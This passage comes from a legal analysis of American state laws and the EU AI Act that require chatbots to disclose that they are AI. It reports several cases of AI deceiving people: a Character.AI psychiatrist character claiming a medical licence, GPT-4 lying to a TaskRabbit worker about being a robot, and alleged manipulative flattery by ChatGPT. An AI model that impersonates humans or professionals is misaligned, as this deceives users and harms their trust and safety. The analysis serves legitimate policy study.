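In a letter sent on 30 August, Consumers Union asked legislators to postpone the bill and improve it, partly because it contained no means of enforcement. The Assembly passed the bill that day by 64 votes to 14, and the Senate agreed to the final version the next day by 32 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018).

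### Enforcement since 2019

The law took effect on 1 July 2019 with no penalty of its own and no clause letting a deceived person sue. For enforcement, it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any unlawful business practice. Under that law, the Attorney General and some local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

A private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property. A customer who paid for Anna's counselling might qualify, but a voter who changed her mind after arguing with a bot would not. It is also doubtful whether a campaign run by volunteers or a foreign government counts as a business practice, so the half of the ban that covers elections may be almost unenforceable through that law.

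Schwartz doubted that courts would let people sue directly under the bot law. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court looked for signs that legislators had wanted to create a private claim, and the bot law's legislative history contains none. The only official forecast of enforcement estimated that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars. Schwartz took this to be enough to pay for less than one full-time lawyer a year.

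Web searches for the Act's name and section number found no prosecution, penalty or private suit that relied on the law. They would miss a complaint recorded only in a court docket or a local news archive. But the two committee analyses of a 2025 bill to strengthen the law also cite no case, though legislators would have had an obvious use for one.

The lack of cases has several possible explanations. An honest company can comply by adding a label, so some probably did. A dishonest operator is hard to identify and may be abroad. A prosecutor who could prove both kinds of intent could usually bring an older charge instead. Schwartz thought that a violation would probably also support a fraud claim if the victim had reasonably relied on the lie. The lack of cases suggests that the law gave prosecutors little that they didn't already have, though it may still have changed some people's behaviour.

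### AB 410: a duty without proof of intent

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced a bill to fill these gaps. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) appears to have kept the 2018 ban and added duties that prosecutors could have enforced without proving intent. Anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure that it disclosed in its first message that it was a bot, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead people about what it was.

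| | March 2018 draft | 2018 law | AB 410, April 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a bot? | Software that a reasonable person cannot tell from a human | An almost wholly automated account | Generative AI that a reasonable person could believe is human |
| Intent | To mislead | To mislead about identity and deceive about content | None for the new duties |
| Subject | Any | A sale or a vote | Any |
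| Platforms | Label or remove within 72 hours, if very large | No duty to police bots | No duty to police bots |
| Penalty | None of its own | None of its own | $1,000 per violation |

The 2018 draft covered a bot only if a reasonable person was unable to detect it. AB 410 required only that a reasonable person *could* believe the bot was human, which is easier to prove than the probable confusion required in trade mark law. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human even when it had no persona, so the AB 410 test would probably have covered most unlabelled chatbots. The Assembly committee meant the test to exclude bots that are obviously not human, such as cartoon characters in video games.

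All three owners of the shop chatbot Anna would have broken this rule if Anna did not introduce itself as a bot, including the owner whose Anna claimed to be human without being told to. Because the penalty was fixed, a careless shop with 10,000 customers would have owed $10 million if a court counted every conversation as a violation, the same as a shop that had deliberately lied to the same number of customers. A better draft would set a range of penalties and let the court consider the owner's state of mind when choosing the amount.

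The word "autonomously" created another problem. The committee wanted to exempt messages that a person had checked, as an earlier California law does for medical messages reviewed by a health professional. An operator could exploit that exemption by paying a clerk to approve hundreds of Anna's replies an hour without reading them, so a drafter would need to require real review.

A drafter who copies the new duties should also limit the old disclosure defence. Otherwise, an operator whose bot disclosed that it was a bot at the start of a conversation, then later denied it, could use the earlier disclosure as a defence.

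The sponsor of AB 410, the National Youth AI Council, called the 2018 standard outdated because it depended on intent. Microsoft supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025). On 29 August 2025 a Senate committee held it "under submission", which in practice shelved it. The bill's record showed no later action as of July 2026. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so reviving AB 410 will require a new bill. A narrower law on companion chatbots did pass in autumn 2025, and it lets users sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

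### The free-speech case against a general rule

A disclosure rule compels speech, which American courts treat as a restriction on free speech that the government must justify. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) gave the first detailed account of what this means for bots. The government must have an important purpose, and the rule must closely fit that purpose.

They thought rules for advertising would be the easiest to defend. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states have been able to require advertisers to make factual disclosures that are reasonably related to preventing deception. Protecting elections could also justify a rule, though election speech is hard to separate from other political speech. California's law covers both subjects.

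Lamo and Calo could think of no purpose that would justify labeling every bot. Some artists want readers to wonder whether a person is writing. Lamo and Calo's example was @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posts tiny fantastical plots and might or might not be automated. A label would spoil the effect, and the artist would have no other way to achieve it. EFF (2018) made a similar argument about bots built to make fun of people who will argue with anything.

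They also doubted that labels would achieve what California wanted. The harm from political bots comes largely from their numbers. Ten thousand accounts can push a slogan into a list of popular topics even if each one's profile contains the word "bot", because few people check the profiles. This is a strong objection to a law aimed at Devumi's customers, but a much weaker one to a ban on AI impersonation in conversation, where one machine deceives one person and a label corrects that person's mistake.

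The need for a close fit makes a bot law hard to draft. A rule for every bot covers artists who harm nobody, but a rule limited to sales and votes singles out particular subjects, so a state cannot defend it as a neutral rule about the manner of speaking, like the size limits on pictures of banknotes in *Regan v. Time*. Lamo and Calo still recommended narrow rules, each with its own justification. That seems right for advertising, where courts readily accept such rules, but a rule about election bots would face a stricter test.

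Their most troubling objection is that enforcement could expose anonymous critics. Suppose a local politician reports an anonymous Twitter account that criticises him as an undisclosed bot. If a person runs the account, they may have to prove it by coming forward, which tells the politician who they are. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political writing, most notably in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), where it struck down a ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. In 2019 Lamo and Calo thought that an accused person could usually prove their humanity just by talking, though they expected this to become harder. Jones and Bergen's results suggest that talking no longer works as proof. The problem is small for a company that sells counselling, since its customers already know whom they are paying. For political accounts, a drafter could require evidence of automation before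 anyone may demand a name.

*I Smell a Bot* is more favourable to the 2018 law, concluding that it would probably survive a challenge. The Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules for political advertising, and disclosing that a speaker is a bot reveals less than naming a donor. The best precedent against the law is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind*, in which the Court applied its strictest test to disclosures that North Carolina required from paid fundraisers.

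Although the intent requirements make the 2018 law hard to enforce, the comment explains that they also make it easier to defend in court. The First Amendment gives little or no protection to deceptive advertising, so a law that reaches only deliberate deceivers restricts little speech that deserves protection.

AB 410 would have given up that advantage. EFF told legislators in 2025 that a rule for all chatbots would be unconstitutional, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this debatable.

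The first was that speech by generative AI may have weaker protection. A chatbot with prewritten answers passes on its programmer's words, but nobody chooses the sentences that a language model produces. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies, Justice Barrett suggested that protection may weaken when software makes the expressive choices instead of a person. But the committee acknowledged that some people carefully shape a model's output to express their own views. The worst impersonators also shape the output, since someone who writes Anna a marriage, a divorce and a denial has chosen much of what she says. The argument therefore works best for chatbots that nobody designed to deceive.

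The second reason was that courts treat plain disclosure rules more leniently than bans, because disclosure rules leave the speaker free to say everything else. The committee quoted *Citizens United v. Schneiderman*, a 2018 decision in which a federal appeals court in New York upheld a rule requiring charities to report their donors to the state. That precedent is now weaker, since the Supreme Court struck down California's similar rule in 2021. The general point is still sound, and a bot's label does not reveal anyone's name unless the operator contests the accusation.

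Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed AB 410, worried about whistleblowers who might one day use bots to publish information safely. One of its members had built a bot that posted a notice whenever a local council planned to discuss surveillance technology. The group asked legislators to keep the rule tied to deception, but was willing to extend it beyond sales and votes. AB 410 would have posed little threat to the council bot, since hardly anyone would mistake it for a person. The bill could have covered a whistleblower's chatbot that talks to reporters, but the chatbot would only have had to disclose that it was a bot, not who owned it.

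## State laws in Maine, Utah and Washington: bans without proof of intent

California's AB 410 would have let the state penalise a bot's operator without proving intent. The bill died, but three other states have laws that work this way. Maine forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that may make a reasonable customer think the chatbot is human. Utah requires a truthful answer when a customer asks whether they are dealing with a human. From January 2027, Washington will require companies that offer companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to try to stop the bots from claiming to be human.

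### Maine: what a reasonable consumer may believe

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade with a consumer in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing that they are dealing with a human being. The only exception is for a business that notifies the consumer, clearly and conspicuously, that they are not dealing with a human being.

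The sentence doesn't mention intent, knowledge or loss, so all three owners of the shop chatbot Anna would break the law if they left it unlabelled. Maine's test is also easier to meet than the test for passing off, because nobody has to show that a substantial number of customers were likely to be fooled, only that a reasonable customer may be. The law would also cover Claire, the bank's voice agent, because the definition of a chatbot includes spoken conversation. It would apply even though Claire's warning about a suspicious payment is true.

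Amy Kuhn, who sponsored the bill, told a legislative committee that it would not ban AI from consumer transactions. In *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 1727* (2025), she argued that customers who know they are dealing with a computer can be more sceptical of the information and products it offers. She thought the danger was greatest when a bot took the place of a doctor or financial adviser. She also complained about a restaurant chain's drive-through bot that she said recorded customers' age and weight. Telling customers that they were dealing with a bot would not prevent this.

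Maine's wording is very close to that of Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a draft that the American consumer group offers to legislators. Both apply to technology that "may mislead or deceive" a reasonable person, mention "textual or aural" communication, and require a clear and conspicuous notice. Kuhn did not mention the model law in her testimony, but the two texts are unlikely to be independent.

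Maine left out three parts of the model. One is an express statement that the practice is unlawful "whether or not any consumer is in fact misled, deceived, or damaged thereby". The omission probably matters little, because a practice that "may mislead" need not have misled anybody. The state can act before there is a victim, as it can with a forged banknote that nobody has spent.

Maine's second omission is more serious. Under the model law, a business that gives a notice still breaks the rule if the consumer "may otherwise reasonably believe they are engaging with a human". In Maine, a notice at the start of the chat appears to be a complete defence, even if Anna later describes her divorce. A court might decide that a notice the bot contradicts is not clear, but the model law covers this case expressly. However, the model law applies only to bots that may fool a reasonable person, so its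 clause, read literally, means that a notice would never help. A drafter who borrows the clause should say that it refers to what people believe after they have seen the notice.

Third, Maine left out the model's remedies. Under the model, any consumer could sue for actual losses plus up to $1,000, a class action could recover up to $10 million, and the state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $5 million. The client who confided in Anna the counsellor could therefore recover money without proving a financial loss. Maine instead treats a breach as a violation of its existing Unfair Trade Practices Act, which Kuhn described as a well-established framework.

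The Maine law also covers only trade with consumers, so it does not protect a restaurant manager who takes a booking from somebody's AI agent, or a voter who argues with a bot about an election.

### Utah: an answer for the customer who asks

Utah acted earlier. Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), anyone who used generative AI to interact with people in matters overseen by the state's Division of Consumer Protection had to disclose it if asked. Members of licensed occupations had to disclose it without being asked, aloud at the start of a spoken conversation and in writing before a written one.

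Legislators replaced this text a year later with a narrower one, now in the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The general duty to disclose AI use applies only to suppliers in consumer transactions, and only when the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or AI. Licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions, which involve collecting sensitive information, such as health or financial data, or giving personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on to make an important decision.

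Utah's general rule requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI only when a customer clearly asks, for example by writing "Am I talking to a real person?" Asking a chatbot whether it has children does not count, even if the customer is completely deceived. The rule therefore protects only people who are already suspicious. But an inspector can test any chatbot in a minute by asking the question and saving the answer, and the rule is easier to defend under the First Amendment because it compels less speech than a notice to every customer.

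Utah's rule would probably not have helped the TaskRabbit worker in Harari's example, who asked whether the customer was a robot and was lied to. GPT-4 was posing as the customer, and the rule requires only the supplier to answer. The rule also covers only AI that composes its own replies with little or no human oversight, so a simple bot that used prewritten answers could deny being a bot without breaking it, though other consumer protection laws might still apply.

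Under another provision worth copying, a business accused of breaking any law the division enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement. If Anna told a customer something false without being instructed to, the law would treat the shop as responsible, which settles the hardest of the three cases about the shop's state of mind.

Utah's law also has a safe harbour. The state will take no action for a missing disclosure if the AI makes clear, at the outset and throughout the conversation, that it is generative AI, is not human, or is an "artificial intelligence assistant". A business would lose this protection if its bot carried a label but later denied being a bot, because the disclosure would not have lasted throughout. California's 2018 law arguably excuses such a bot. Utah's consumer protection division may also make rules on which forms of disclosure are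 good enough, so companies need not wait for a court to decide.

The division's director can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation without going to court. A judge can impose the same fine, make the business give up the money it earned from the violation, and order that money paid to the people it injured. Each violation of an order carries a penalty of up to $5,000. AB 410 instead sets a fixed penalty.

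In 2025 Utah also passed rules for mental health chatbots. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI before a user can reach its features, and the chatbot may not advertise a product during a conversation unless it clearly identifies the advertisement.

### Washington: a bot that must not contradict its notice

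The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial and not human, at the beginning and at least every three hours after that, or every hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or aims the product at minors. Unlike in Maine, the operator cannot skip the notice by arguing that no reasonable person would be fooled. Governor Bob Ferguson requested the bill, which passed the House 74 to 21 and the Senate 43 to 5.

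The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when someone asks, and from producing anything that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. Lawyers at DLA Piper consider this the most demanding rule of its kind, since several other states have one only for minors (Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The rule seems to cover Anna's story about her divorce even if she never uses the word "human", because a machine cannot have been married, and so it deals with the weakness in Maine's law.

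The "reasonable measures" standard makes companies liable for carelessness. A company that instructed its model not to claim to be human, tested it and corrected the failures it found would probably not be liable for an occasional lapse, but one that never tested the model probably would be. This compromise is sensible because language models do not follow instructions perfectly.

The Washington rule has no exception for fiction. If a user asks an AI companion to play a ship's captain and the captain mentions his mother, the reply arguably conflicts with the notice, though it deceives nobody. A court could avoid this absurd result by holding that reasonable measures need not prevent stories that users request. Maine's test avoids the problem because a reasonable consumer who asked for a captain knows the captain is fictional.

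Most business chatbots are exempt. A customer-service bot apparently loses its exemption only if it both sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to elicit emotion, because the law joins the two conditions with "and". For a voice-activated speaker the law uses "or", so meeting either condition is enough to lose the exemption. The shop's Anna is therefore almost certainly exempt, while Anna the counsellor, who remembers her clients and sympathises with them, is a companion.

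The table applies the three laws to the examples used so far.

| Conduct | Maine | Utah | Washington from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's unlabelled Anna lets customers think she is human | Unlawful | Lawful until a customer clearly asks | Probably exempt |
| Claire phones the bank's customers without a disclosure | Unlawful | Probably lawful until a customer clearly asks | Probably exempt |
| Anna the counsellor has no label | Unlawful | Unlawful under the mental health rules | Unlawful |
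| Anna the counsellor gives a notice, then describes her divorce | Probably lawful | Probably lawful unless she gives a false answer when asked | Unlawful unless the operator took reasonable measures |
| A campaign's bot argues about an election | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Twelve laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve states had enacted laws on companion chatbots. Tobey and colleagues list three where the laws were in force (New York, California and Hawaii) and nine where they will take effect in 2027 (Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington). All twelve require a clear and conspicuous notice that the user is dealing with AI. They differ in when the notice must appear, what form it takes and whether it protects everybody or only minors, as Gluck and Fryc (2026) observed of chatbot proposals generally in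 *Common Chatbot Provisions*.

New York requires a notice at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243 requires one only if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and it requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors. Oregon also has a reasonable-person test, but Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) quotes the test as whether such a person "would believe" they were dealing with a natural person. That is harder to prove than Maine's "may mislead", so a chatbot that fools a third of reasonable people might not need a notice.

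Users can sue in some states. In California, an injured person can claim at least $1,000, along with legal fees and an order to stop. In Oregon, an injured person can claim their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington's law treats a breach as a violation of the state's Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general or a consumer can sue. Because California and Oregon both require an injury, someone who was fooled but not harmed may have no claim there. Public Citizen's model would let any consumer sue.

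Tobey and colleagues found that every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska define a chatbot almost as broadly as Maine does, as anything that simulates human conversation, but then exempt business uses. These laws are oddly targeted if the aim is to prevent AI impersonation. People who download a companion app usually know that it is software, but a customer who opens a support chat with "Anna" may well not, and in most of these states the notice rule doesn't cover that customer.

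The legislators were mostly worried about emotional attachment to chatbots. Washington's law begins with findings that companion chatbots can imitate empathy and affection, and that minors may become dependent on them. Operators must therefore take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from forming romantic bonds with minors, or from acting lonely or guilty when a minor tries to leave. Oregon forbids companion chatbots to tell minors that they are sentient or to simulate emotional dependence on them. These rules partly meet Pasquale's objection to machines that feign emotion, which notices do not meet, because they forbid a few displays of feeling to minors outright.

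### Bots with medical licences

Some states have acted against chatbots without waiting for these laws. In the clearest case, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued the company behind Character.AI on 1 May 2026. Character.AI is a site where people create AI characters and talk to those that others have made. According to the department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the site has over twenty million monthly users and more than eighteen million characters.

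A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had exchanged messages with Emilie about 45,500 times. The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". Emilie also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there and gave an invalid licence number.

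The state sued under the Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine or offer to, and asked the court to order the company to stop. It did not accuse the company of passing Emilie off as human. A human impostor who told the investigator the same things would have broken the same law. The state does not have to show that any individual was injured, so it could sue based on one investigator's conversation.

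According to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice*, the company pointed to disclaimers that its characters were fictional and that users should not rely on them for professional advice. These would be a fairly good defence to a charge under Maine's law, since few people who read them would think Emilie was human. They are a weaker defence to a charge about the licence because, by the standard of *Norman v Bennett*, a general statement that characters are fictional is much less precise than a licence number given in answer to a direct question.

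White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reported that characters on five other sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, also gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when a reporter prompted them. In some tests the reporter had written the description that made the character a doctor, so the bot was playing a part its user had requested. The tests show that the sites did not block such claims, but not how often a patient would meet one by accident.

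Virtually every state has licensing boards that could bring a case like Pennsylvania's, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026). Character.AI's answer to the complaint was due by 1 September. In October the company entered bankruptcy, and a group of attorneys general asked the court to address minors' protection and privacy before any sale of its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. A buyer that kept the psychiatrist characters would presumably face the same accusation.

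Most jobs need no licence, so licensing law protects the word "doctor" but not "friend" or "customer adviser". Legislators have begun to add similar protections for professional titles to chatbot laws. Several of the twelve laws forbid companies to let a companion chatbot present itself as a mental health professional, and Colorado's extends the ban to other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight more state laws on mental health chatbots alone.

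Other attorneys general have used general consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, alleging that it exposed children to sexual conduct and substance abuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the suits as mainly about the safety of ChatGPT, especially for minors.

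Two of the claims in Arizona's suit bear on impersonation. Arizona alleges that OpenAI deceived customers by hiding its use of human-like behaviour and flattery to make them dependent, and that it acted unfairly by offering "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone mistook ChatGPT for a person. The first will be difficult to prove because every user can see the human-like manner, so Arizona will have to persuade a court that its purpose was hidden. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, also among the eight, have companion-chatbot laws that take effect only in 2027. General consumer law let them sue before then.

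### The contest over exemptions

State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Companies had an interest in common wording across so many bills. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska and found that all six resembled Oregon's law but would be easier on companies.

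Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service, which could have excused Meta and Google, whose chatbots appear inside their other products. The bills also restricted lawsuits by users, and those with the tightest restrictions let only the attorney general enforce them. They also limited when a company had to treat a user as a minor. In Arizona's bill, for example, the extra duties applied only to minors with accounts.

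Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when discussing individual provisions with legislators. His group also criticised the provisions on minors. It thought Hawaii's could force companies to verify users' ages, which Bagchi said they could not do without invading privacy.

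The privacy argument has some merit, as it did against Harari's penalties for platforms, but it does not justify exempting chatbots inside other services. A chatbot can disclose that it is not human without collecting any information about the user, and people are, if anything, more likely to mistake a chatbot for a human in a messaging app than in a dedicated AI app.

The limits on private lawsuits matter because attorneys general are short of staff. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that attorneys general often have to ask legislators for money. Business groups argue that private suits invite frivolous claims. Deceived users seldom know that they have a claim, so a law that allows private suits would still need a public inspector to ask bots what they are.

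By September, all of the six states except Arizona had companion-chatbot laws, though Nebraska's passed in a different bill. Hawaii, where Google had lobbied, was the only state without an exemption for business bots, so companies did not get everything they might have wanted.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption, but as of April 2026 its proposals for AI safeguards had stalled. The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states through an executive order, signed in December 2025. The order told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides them. It also provided for a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

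The order exempts child safety protections. The law firm Baker Botts thought this exemption would probably cover the core provisions of most chatbot bills, but was less certain to protect bills covering all users, like Oregon's. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reports that White House officials also privately urged Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to change AI bills in April, and that some people familiar with the talks took this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills.

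The Justice Department's first success came in a case that did not concern chatbots posing as people. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act, which is separate from the state's companion-chatbot law. The department joined the case two weeks later, and the court soon halted enforcement of the Act, after the Colorado attorney general had already agreed to a pause. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, reported in June that the FTC's statement was more than two months late.

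It would be hard to argue that Maine's law conflicts with the FTC's power in this area, though the law can look open to that challenge because it protects adults and was not written for child safety. The FTC's power comes from a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and a state law that makes a business admit that its salesman is a machine has the same purpose.

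## Article 50 of the EU AI Act, with the Chinese and Korean rules

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act binds the provider, the company that built the AI system, whereas most of the American laws bind businesses that use chatbots with customers. The provider must design any system meant to interact directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, given the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". As in Maine, nobody has to prove an intention to deceive.

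European judges developed the quoted phrase in the 1990s to decide whether labels and brand names mislead shoppers, so EU legislators have already borrowed from the law on misleading goods.

### The average consumer

A German company sold eggs under a name meaning "six-grain, ten fresh eggs", although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. A German court asked the European Court of Justice whether to judge such a label by what real shoppers believe or by an objective standard. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), the Court told national judges to consider the presumed expectations of an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A judge who found this particularly difficult could order a survey.

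The Court also used the average consumer in trade mark law, in *Lloyd Schuhfabrik* (1999), a dispute between the shoe brands Lloyd and Loint's. It added that consumers rarely see two marks side by side, rely on an imperfect memory, and pay more attention to some goods than to others. The EU wrote the average consumer into its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in 2005. British judges inherited the idea, and in *Iconix* they considered how the average consumer would see football boots when looking down at them on someone else's feet.

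A circumspect shopper is harder to mislead than the shoppers in the plastic lemon case, who went by the shape and ignored the label. The standard therefore tends to favour sellers, though later rulings have made the average consumer more realistic. In *Teekanne* (2015), which concerned a fruit tea with raspberries and vanilla flowers pictured on the box but not present in the tea, the Court held that an accurate list of ingredients may not be enough to correct a false impression. In *Compass Banca* (2024), it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

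Article 50(1) uses the standard in a way that favours the public. A trade mark owner has to show that the average consumer would probably be confused, whereas an AI provider who gives no notice has to show that the truth would be obvious. If a chatbot fooled one careful user in ten, a claim based on likely confusion might fail, but it would not be obvious that the chatbot was an AI. The Act also refers to a "natural person" instead of a consumer, so it protects a restaurant manager who takes a booking from somebody's AI agent.

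### When AI is obvious

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the exception, though they do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, a provider should work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people it did not have in mind, and then ask how well informed and observant an average member of that audience is.

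The Commission would allow the exception for obvious AI only where "almost no doubt" remains. It accepts that the AI is obvious in a coding assistant available only to professional developers, in a home appliance that answers questions about itself, and in the characters of a single-player game, but not in a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers may take for a person's. A human profile picture or a natural voice counts against the provider. So does a lifelike robot pet, because its owner may mistake it for an animal. The duty is therefore broader than a ban on AI impersonation of humans.

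The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one, as happened in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

The guidelines are easier to challenge on vulnerable people. The Commission says that a provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public can use the system and the public includes children, elderly people or others to whom it would be less obvious that the system is an AI. Almost every consumer product fits that description. But under the 2005 directive, judges take the viewpoint of a vulnerable group only if the practice is likely to distort the decisions of that group alone. A provider could argue that the Commission has replaced the average person with the most easily deceived one, and the Court of Justice would have to decide whether the Act allows that.

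### What counts as telling people

Providers may choose the form of the notice, but it must be clear, easy to tell apart from everything else on the screen, and no later than the first interaction. The Commission says a single prominent notice will usually do. It rejects several weaker methods if a company uses nothing else:

- a line in the terms and conditions
- a general statement that services on a website use AI
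- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"
- on the telephone, a distinctive tone without words

The counselling company whose terms said it "may use automated tools" would fail on the first ground and probably the second. Claire, the bank's voice agent, would have to say at the start of each call that she is an AI. These rules set roughly the same standard for disclosure as *Norman v Bennett* sets for disclaimers.

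The Commission also expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health and financial advice, AI companions, and services that children or elderly people use. The system must identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or the conversation suggests that the person is confused. A client who asks Anna the counsellor how Anna's children are should therefore be told that Anna is an AI, whereas in Utah the client would have to ask outright whether Anna is human.

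AI agents that make bookings or send emails must disclose that they are AI and name the person they act for. If a provider cannot predict when its agent will interact with a human, it should build the agent to identify itself as AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with one. The duty to name the user resembles Pasquale's fourth rule, that every system should indicate who controls it. The Act itself requires only that people be informed they are dealing with an AI system, so a provider could reasonably dispute this duty.

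### What the duty leaves out

The duty covers only direct, two-way interaction. @MagicRealismBot, Lamo and Calo's example of a bot that posts stories but does not reply to anyone, would apparently fall outside it. So would a customer-service worker who uses AI to draft replies. The Commission has anticipated that a company might hire a clerk to approve Anna's messages unread. The mere possibility of human review does not exempt the company, which must give the notice unless people properly review the messages and send them as the customer's main contact.

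Systems built solely for scientific research are also exempt, an exception that Turing tests need. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human.

People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, but the product's provider still has duties of its own. If a man lets an AI agent chat to his matches on a dating site, the agent's provider must have designed it to tell them that it is an AI. If he asks a chatbot for replies and pastes them in himself, the Act does not protect his matches, because they are not talking to the AI.

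The law-enforcement exception lets investigators use an AI undercover agent that does not disclose that it is AI. EU or national law must authorise this, with safeguards for other people's rights, but the law does not have to mention AI. An old statute on undercover policing might be enough, even if legislators had in mind a human officer who could hold only a few conversations at a time. The exception does not cover systems through which the public reports crimes, such as a police chatbot or a bank's fraud line.

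### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50(1), which requires chatbots to tell people that they are AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. A regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July and postponed several other deadlines, but COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that it did not change this one. Existing chatbots got no extra time to comply, though existing generative systems were given until 2 December to meet a separate duty, in Article 50(2), to put machine-readable marks in their output.

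National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the duty. The Commission's AI Office enforces it for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments expanded the Office's role. The authorities can investigate on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. A rival counselling practice could therefore report Anna without proving the goodwill that a passing-off claim requires. The Act gives deceived people no claim for compensation.

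The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a shop with a turnover of €1 million that built its own chatbot would risk at most €30,000. A company can break the rule without intending to, but the authority considers intent, carelessness and the harm done when deciding whether to fine it and how much. California's AB 410 set a fixed penalty, which did not allow this flexibility.

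News reports up to September 2026 mentioned no fine or order under Article 50, which is unsurprising so soon after it took effect.

### The ban on posing as a customer

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains a stricter rule on false identity. Its annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including a trader "falsely representing oneself as a consumer". The authority does not have to ask what an average consumer would have believed, or whether the lie changed anyone's decision.

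The ban concerns whom a speaker represents. If a shop's bot writes on a forum, "I bought these boots last winter and they still don't leak," the shop breaks the rule even if no reader believes the post. Labelling the bot as AI would not fix this, because it would still be falsely claiming to be a customer. An employee who wrote the same sentence would also break the rule. But the shop's ordinary customer service chatbot, Anna, does not break this rule by seeming human, because everyone knows that it speaks for the shop.

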